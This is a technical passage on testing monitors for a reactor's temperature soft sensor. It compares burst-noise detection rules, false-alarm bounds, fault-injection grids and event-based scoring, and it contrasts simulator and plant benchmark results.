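A soft sensor that averages the last minute never exceeds its allowed error, so for that sensor the bursts are a maintenance problem and no reason to distrust the estimate. A soft sensor that uses only the latest reading exceeds the allowed error in every burst, yet its root-mean-square error over an hour is 0.80, which looks acceptable. The plant has to decide whether the limit applies to the hourly error or to the error at each moment. If the estimate controls a fast valve, the error at each moment matters.

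Results for forecasting models are consistent with this. Windmann and colleagues tested predictions of the transformer's oil temperature six hours ahead. They found that noise raised the error of a naive forecast to 7.5 times its clean level, because a naive forecast repeats individual past readings along with their noise. No trained or pretrained model's error grew by as large a factor, even under the fault that affected it most.

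The monitor should therefore measure noise over about as many readings as the soft sensor effectively uses. For a neural network, this number is not obvious from the length of the input window, because the network may not average over the whole window. A model that depends on the rate of change can react strongly to a burst even if it receives an hour of data. Engineers have to determine the number by adding bursts of different lengths to validation recordings. They should also check the temperature controller, because it may pass the noise on to the coolant valve even when the soft sensor's estimate stays accurate.

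### Rules that catch short bursts

A rule for detecting short bursts should use the size of the deviations, not only the number of threshold crossings. The table compares four rules that each raise about one false alarm every 12 days when the noise level is 0.1 °C. The noise level in the last row is the root mean square of the deviations from the expected readings.

| Rule | Detects a burst at 0.3 °C | Detects a burst at 0.4 °C |
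|---|---|---|
| Three readings in a row beyond 0.258 °C | 13% | 28% |
| Three of the last five beyond 0.278 °C | 24% | 48% |
| One reading beyond 0.489 °C | 42% | 71% |
| Noise level over the last five readings above 0.268 °C | 55% | 81% |

Waiting for several threshold crossings speeds up the detection of a small lasting bias but works poorly for strong noise that ends after five readings. For that noise, a single high threshold works much better, and combining the sizes of all five deviations works best. These results were calculated for independent Gaussian noise. Sensors that produce extreme readings more often need higher thresholds, which engineers should set using held-out recordings. A single spike of six times the noise level also triggers the combined rule, so the software should require at least two large deviations before it classifies the event as a burst.

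A five-reading window is a poor detector of moderate noise that lasts. Longer windows are needed for that:

| Window | Threshold for noise level | Detects a five-reading burst at 0.4 °C | Detects lasting noise of 0.2 °C, per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 readings | 0.268 °C | 81% | 11% |
| 20 readings | 0.181 °C | 68% | 69% |
| 100 readings | 0.135 °C | 37% | Nearly 100% |

Each threshold allows one false crossing in a million readings, so running all three windows can at most triple the false alarms. To keep the total unchanged, engineers can allow each window a third as many false crossings, which raises the five-reading threshold to 0.277 °C and lowers its detection rate only from 81% to 79%. The longest window should keep its limit of 0.17 °C, since the soft sensor tolerates noise well above 0.135 °C.

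Tolerated noise is a problem for the shortest window too. If the thermometer's noise rises to a constant 0.15 °C, which is still within the validated conditions, the estimate from five readings crosses the 0.268 °C threshold about 25 times an hour. Keeping the same low false-alarm rate under constant noise of 0.2 °C would require a threshold of 0.54 °C, and the rule would then detect only 11% of the bursts, because five readings cannot reliably distinguish noise at the limit from noise at twice the limit.

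The software can solve most of this problem by dividing the short-window noise level by a robust estimate of the background, such as the median of successive differences over the last 15 minutes. The bursts raise this median by only about 5%, which makes it poor for detecting bursts but good for measuring the noise between them. The rule then fires when the noise over five readings reaches about 2.7 times the background, or slightly more to allow for error in the median. The limit of 0.17 °C on the long window still applies, so a gradual rise in the background cannot hide the fault.

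A monitor can also count extreme readings. In normal Gaussian noise, about ten readings an hour deviate by more than 0.3 °C. With the bursts, about 90 do, although the long-run noise level rises by only a third. An alarm triggered by six or more such readings in a five-minute window would give a false alarm about once every 18 days and would detect the bursts in 84% of windows. The count uses almost no memory and works for bursts of any length. However, it cannot distinguish bursts from scattered spikes, and its threshold should also scale with the background noise.

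A burst counter keeps a record of recent bursts without raising an alarm for each one. The software records a burst when the five-reading noise level exceeds 0.227 °C, a lower threshold that detects 90% of the bursts at 0.4 °C and about half of those at 0.25 °C. Crossings within ten readings of each other count as one burst. Normal noise then produces at most one false record in about three hours. The alarm sounds only after three bursts within ten minutes, which would happen by chance about once in two months. On the reactor, it usually sounds at the third burst, a little over three minutes after the first.

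The alarm should stay on until an hour has passed without a burst. It responds late to the first bursts, so if the soft sensor controls a fast valve, the software should also hold the last good estimate for a few seconds whenever it records a burst. Holding the estimate by mistake every three hours does little harm.

Catching rare bursts requires counting them over a longer period and using a stricter threshold. With a threshold of 0.268 °C, ideal Gaussian noise would produce three bursts within 24 hours less than once in eight years, though this would happen more often in practice. The counter can also keep daily totals to show whether bursts are becoming more frequent, because a loose contact that produces five bursts one week and 50 the next is probably close to failing.

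The list of validated conditions should limit both the average noise level over a long window and the peak level over the number of readings that matters to the soft sensor. If the tests used only constant noise, stronger bursts are outside the validated conditions even when the average is low. Engineers can later relax the peak limit if tests with bursts show that the model tolerates them.

For each burst, the software should save the raw readings from a minute before to a minute after, with exact time stamps. Maintenance staff can compare these times with the logs of nearby motors and pumps. Bursts that begin whenever one motor starts suggest interference from that motor, while bursts on several channels at once suggest a problem with a shared power supply or cable. Windmann and colleagues cite a measuring buoy whose low battery disturbed all the temperature channels at once.

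## Testing the monitor before relying on it

Most of the false-alarm and detection rates calculated so far assume independent Gaussian noise, and real sensors depart from this in ways that are hard to predict. Klymenko's software, for example, detected a smaller share of events in recorded signals than in synthetic data. A plant therefore has to measure the rates of its own monitor, in this order:

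1. Freeze the settings.
2. Count false alarms on long recordings of normal operation.
3. Add artificial faults to recorded data.
4. Replay recordings of past incidents.
5. Run the monitor silently in the plant.

False alarms come before faults because a monitor that raises alarms constantly would detect every fault.

### Freezing the settings

Engineers should fix the monitor's settings before the test, including the thresholds, window lengths, alarm rules, reference data, software version and scoring rules, such as how late an alarm may come and still count as a detection. If they can still move a threshold after seeing the results, they will tend to choose the value that suits that recording. They should split their recordings by time into one part for the reference data, one for tuning and one for the test. If the monitor fails the test and they change a threshold, they need a fresh recording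 for the next attempt.

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) fixed the permitted false-alarm rate before seeing any result. The software stored the code version and a fingerprint of the input data for every run, so a result based on outdated data would be easy to find. A plant can do the same with little effort.

### Hours of normal data

Engineers run the complete alarm logic on the test recordings and count the alarms. Real faults that nobody noticed at the time may have caused some of them, so the engineers also check the raw readings. They count any alarm they cannot explain as false.

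Even a recording without alarms leaves some doubt about the rate. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. This equals 5% when

$$\lambda T = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

If the monitor raises no alarms in a recording of $T$ hours, the 95% upper bound on its alarm rate is about $3/T$ per hour, because at any higher rate an alarm would have occurred with more than 95% probability. If it raises one alarm, the bound is about $4.7/T$ per hour.

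| Claim | Hours needed with no alarm | Hours needed with one alarm |
|---|---|---|
| At most one false alarm a day | 72 | 114 |
| At most one a week | 504 (3 weeks) | 797 |
| At most one in 30 days | 2,160 (90 days) | 3,416 |

*Zero Failure Calculations*, a guide by the software company PTC to the same problem in equipment testing, warns about a lower estimate of the failure rate. This estimate, about $0.69/T$, is the rate at which a test would end without a failure half the time. After 72 hours without a false alarm, it gives a rate of one false alarm in 104 hours, although one in 24 hours would also be consistent with the data.

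The bound applies only to the conditions in the recording. If the reactor makes grade B a tenth of the time, collecting 72 hours of grade B takes 30 days. For start-ups, it makes more sense to count start-ups than hours. Twelve start-ups without a false alarm are still consistent with a false-alarm probability of up to 22% per start-up.

The bound also assumes that false alarms are independent, but they often come in clusters. If thunderstorms cause most of them, a month without false alarms may only mean that there were no storms. Adding up hours from several sensors can mislead for the same reason. *Data-Driven Thermal Anomaly Detection in Large Battery Packs* (2022) describes a false-alarm test on 24 hours of normal data from 25 groups of battery cells. That makes 600 group-hours, but if all the groups ran on the same day, they shared that day's temperature and load.

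### Adding faults to recorded data

The battery researchers then added faults of increasing size, including loose temperature and voltage leads, and plotted the share of missed faults against fault size. A plant can run similar tests just inside and just outside every limit on its list of validated conditions. For example, the reactor's monitor should accept a temperature reading that freezes for 25 seconds and raise an alarm for one that freezes for 35.

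The engineers need to test intermittent noise over a grid of amplitudes, burst lengths and duty cycles, because all three affect detection. They add the noise at random start times in the test recordings. As in validation, they have to allow for the thermometer's own noise, so a burst with 0.4 °C of total noise needs 0.387 °C of added noise. They should add it before any software rounds, clips or filters the readings, because noise from a real fault would enter at that point.

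The counts in the table are invented for illustration, but they are roughly what independent Gaussian noise would produce. The monitor raises an alarm if it records three bursts within ten minutes or if the noise level over 100 readings exceeds 0.17 °C. Each entry gives the number of one-hour runs with an alarm, out of 20.

| Burst length (readings) | Duty cycle | Seconds from one burst to the next | Alarms at 0.2 °C (tolerated) | Alarms at 0.3 °C | Alarms at 0.4 °C |
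|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 200 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | 5% | 40 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 1% | 500 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 5% | 100 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 1% | 2,000 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| 20 | 5% | 400 | 7 | 19 | 20 |

The monitor detects the reactor's usual bursts, five readings in every 100, in all 20 runs. If the same bursts come every 500 seconds, it misses most of them, because three never fall within ten minutes and one is too short to raise the 100-reading noise level much. At the same duty cycle, the monitor detects shorter bursts more reliably because they recur more often, and longer ones because they affect the 100-reading window more. Averaging the results over the grid would hide these misses. A second counter that covers 24 hours would detect the bursts that the monitor now misses.

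The 0.2 °C column shows how often the monitor raises needless alarms, since the soft sensor tolerates this much noise. Bursts of five readings at a 5% duty cycle set off the alarm in 18 of 20 runs. The plant can accept these alarms as early warnings of a loose connector, but they should then prompt maintenance without taking the soft sensor out of use.

Twenty runs per entry are enough to find large gaps. However, even if the monitor detects all 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that it detects at least 95% of cases takes 59 runs without a miss.

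When engineers add faults to a recording, the recorded controller cannot react to them. A real controller would respond to a biased thermometer by adjusting the temperature until the reading looked normal. In an altered recording the bias stays visible, so the test makes detection look too easy. Engineers should test such faults in a simulation that includes the controller, or on the real equipment under supervision.

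### Scoring by event

Ranking scores such as the AUROC average over all thresholds, including many that no plant would use. Suppose a detector's scores follow a Gaussian distribution for both normal and faulty readings, and the fault moves their mean by three standard deviations. The AUROC is 0.98, but with the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector flags only 46% of faulty readings. At one reading a second, it also raises $3{,}600 \times 0.001 = 3.6$ false alarms an hour. If the plant can tolerate only one a day, the threshold must be higher, and the detector then flags just 11% of faulty readings.

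A second detector might give 80% of faulty readings a higher score than any normal reading, but score the other 20% no differently from normal ones. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.90, but it flags 80% of faulty readings within the same budget. A plant that chose by AUROC would choose the first detector, which flags fewer faulty readings within that budget.

Scoring each reading separately also gives long events more weight than short ones because they contain more readings, which *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) criticises. For example, in one hour a thermometer might freeze for ten minutes (600 readings) and produce 30 noise bursts of five readings each in the remaining time. A detector that finds only the frozen period flags 600 of the 750 faulty readings, or 80%, but only one of the 31 events. A detector that flags a single reading in each event finds all 31 events but only 4% of the faulty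 readings.

A common remedy, called point adjustment, counts every reading of an event as detected if the detector flagged at least one, so even random guessing can score well. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged readings that are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty readings that are flagged). A detector that flags 1% of all readings at random has an F1 score of 0.02 for this hour, but point adjustment raises it to about 0.88 because at least one random flag almost certainly falls within the ten-minute fault. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, compared real detectors with random ones and found that point adjustment offers very little protection against inflated scores.

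Scoring only by event can also fail. If a continuous run of false flags counts as one error, a detector can score well by flagging the entire recording, as *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) explains. That paper combines precision per reading with recall per event, which prevents this problem but doesn't account for detection delay. Most scores account poorly for delay, according to *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025).

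A plant can report the share of events detected, the detection delay and the false alarms per hour separately for each fault and operating mode, instead of a single score. An alarm should count as a detection only if it begins after the fault does and within the permitted delay. The delay figures should include missed events as "no alarm", because leaving them out makes a poor monitor seem fast.

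### Simulators and real plants

Engineers can generate unlimited faults in a simulator, but the detection rates measured there may not hold in a plant. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 detection methods, 26 of them based on deep learning, on data from the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant, and on recordings from a small distillation plant in Germany. The plant recordings cover water, a mixture of butanol and water, and a group of ethers.

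| | Simulator | Distillation plant |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 score | 0.859 | 0.532 |
| Average AUPRC | 0.906 | 0.361 |

No method exceeded an F1 score of 0.718 on any of the plant datasets. Hartung and colleagues attribute this to plant sensors that were 5 to 20 times noisier than the simulated ones, faults that developed gradually, and controllers that partly hid the faults.

Part of the drop may come from the share of anomalous readings, which also affects both scores. In the butanol test data, that share was 41%, so a monitor that flagged every reading would have an ordinary F1 score of 0.58. The methods averaged 0.54, but Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 based on overlapping time segments, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Still, many of the methods seem to have done little better than a constant alarm.

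The ranking of methods depended on the score used. In their supporting information, Hartung and colleagues rank GenAD first of 30 methods on the ether data by AUPRC but 29th by F1. They conclude that deep learning does better than classical methods on plant data, with a best average F1 score of 0.624 against 0.562. But the 0.624 combines the scores of the deep methods that did best on different datasets, while the 0.562 is the average for a single classical method. The best single deep method averaged 0.590. When scores were averaged over all the methods in each group, the classical methods ranked fourth of six groups by F1 and first by AUPRC.

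Blakely's October 2026 preprint builds on this comparison. It tests 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on recordings from a test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The detectors include PCA, Hotelling's $T^2$, an autoencoder and several methods that learn how channels depend on one another. The earlier comparison used different faults for each process, whereas Blakely applied the same types of artificial disturbance to both, scaled to each sensor's normal range. Blakely reported detection at a fixed false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is about three false alarms a day with one decision every 30 seconds. The same rate on the reactor's thermometer would produce 86 false alarms a day.

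The two neural detectors' detection rates on the simulator did not carry over to the sodium facility. On the simulator, the better of the two flagged at least 89% of the disturbed readings for two of seven disturbances. On the sodium facility, neither flagged more than 12% for any disturbance. For a disturbance that gradually made sensors noisier and less precise, the best neural result fell from 79% on the simulator to zero on the facility, while the best classical detector flagged nearly all the disturbed readings on both.

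The detectors' ranking carried over better between the two processes. At the 0.1% false-positive rate, the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$, where 1 means identical order and 0 no relation) was 0.54, and about 22% of detector pairs swapped order. The correlation was positive at every rate tested, but its statistical significance depended on how the results were combined, so Blakely claims only a positive association. Rankings also agreed less between two disturbances in the same process than between the two processes. Engineers shortlisting detectors may therefore learn more from testing on another plant with the faults they expect than from testing on their own plant with different faults.

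The study has several limits:

- The disturbances represent deliberate manipulation of the data, and Blakely added them to recordings in which the controllers could not respond.
- About 96% of the labelled segments from the facility were steady operation, and none was a start-up or shutdown.
- The thresholds came from data on which the detectors had trained, and the test periods lay within the training period.
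- The simulator and the facility are different processes, so the comparison cannot show whether simulation itself caused the difference.
- The detection rates count readings, so a low rate does not prove that a detector missed the whole disturbance.

Blakely found that the classical detectors performed best on plant data, while Hartung and colleagues preferred the deep ones. The two studies used different faults, scores and plants, so neither result is enough to choose a detector for another plant.

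### Replaying incidents and running silently

Engineers can test the monitor by replaying recordings of past incidents, which contain real faults and the controller's real response. They should start each replay long enough before the incident to fill the monitor's windows, then compare when the alarm was raised with when operators noticed the problem. They should leave out any incident that they used to design the monitor.

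Most plants have only a few recordings of past faults, and these are mostly of obvious faults because someone had to notice them. If the database stored one-minute averages, short bursts of noise may also be missing. Public recordings can help check the software. *NoBOOM* provides labelled chemical process data from a running process at the chemical company BASF and from laboratory and pilot plants. However, a plant still needs to test the monitor on its own process, even if detection rates on public data are good.

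In the last step, the monitor runs on live data and logs its alarms without showing them to the operators. An engineer reviews the log every day and passes on anything dangerous. Running live exposes problems that cannot be found with recordings, such as late messages, wrong time stamps and windows that stay empty after a restart. The engineers should also recompute a few days of alarms from stored full-rate data and check that they match the live ones.

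The silent run is a good time for physical tests. A technician can briefly disconnect a spare thermometer, or feed a noisy signal into its cable, to check the whole path from the terminal to the alarm log. Someone should also stop the monitor without warning to see whether the receiving system detects the missing heartbeat. The run has to be long enough to support the claimed false-alarm rate. For example, a claim of one false alarm a week requires at least three weeks. If the engineers change a setting, the run must start again.

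### Checking whether alarms matter

A monitor can detect every added fault and still be of little use if the faults do not affect the soft sensor. To check whether they do, engineers compare the soft sensor's error on flagged and unflagged data. They need true values for both, from validation recordings or laboratory samples. They should take some samples at random times, because sampling only after alarms does not reveal the errors that the monitor misses.

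Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for this, which Dario and colleagues later used for their runway monitors. Give each of $n$ estimates a safety score $S$, for example 0 if the plant acts on a harmful error and 1 otherwise. Then

$$\text{safety gain} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \left(S_i^{\text{with monitor}} - S_i^{\text{without}}\right), \qquad \text{residual hazard} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \left(S_i^{\text{perfect model}} - S_i^{\text{with monitor}}\right).$$

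The two add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor. The third measure, availability cost, is the useful work that the plant loses because of the monitor. Here is an invented result for 400 of the soft sensor's estimates, where an error above 2 percentage points counts as harmful:

| | Harmful error | Acceptable error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| No alarm | 4 | 336 | 340 |

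If every alarm triggers a safe fallback, the safety gain is 36/400, or 9%, and the residual hazard is 1%. If each needless fallback loses one usable estimate, the availability cost is 6%. Harmful errors make up 60% of the flagged estimates but only about 1% of the unflagged ones, so the alarms help identify harmful errors. If the shares had been similar, the engineers would have to reconsider which changes the monitor should detect.

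They should investigate each of the four missed errors. If a threshold was too loose, they can tighten it and repeat the tests. If the cause was concept drift with normal inputs, only laboratory samples could have revealed it. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) provides a sequential test for a rise in the model's error. The test works with delayed true values and controls the false-alarm rate.

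The calculation assumes that the fallback is safe, but the safety gain can be negative, for instance if a false alarm triggers a dangerous shutdown. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes how to include such effects by simulating the same scenarios with and without the monitor and counting the accidents avoided and the needless interventions. Guerin and colleagues also stress that the results hold only for one model in one area of use, so the plant has to repeat the comparison after retraining the soft sensor.

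### Evidence for a reviewer

Whoever approves the monitor should ask for the following evidence.

| Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Settings and scoring rules with a date and software version | The date is later than the first test results |
| Hours of normal data, number of alarms and 95% upper bound for each operating mode | One total for all modes, or hours that include tuning data |
| The full grid of added faults, with the number of runs in each entry | Only an average, or no tests just inside the validated limits |
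| Events detected, delays and false alarms per hour | Only an AUROC or F1 score |
| The source of each result: simulation, altered recording, real incident or live operation | Detection rates from a simulator presented as plant performance |
| All replayed incidents, including missed ones | The engineers used the same incidents to design the monitor |
| The log of the silent run, with an explanation for each alarm and the results of the physical tests | Settings changed during the run without a restart of the count |
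| Model error with and without an alarm, and a probable cause for every harmful error without one | True values only from periods with alarms |
| A list of untested conditions and of changes that require a new test, such as a new thermometer, product grade or model version | No untested conditions on the list |
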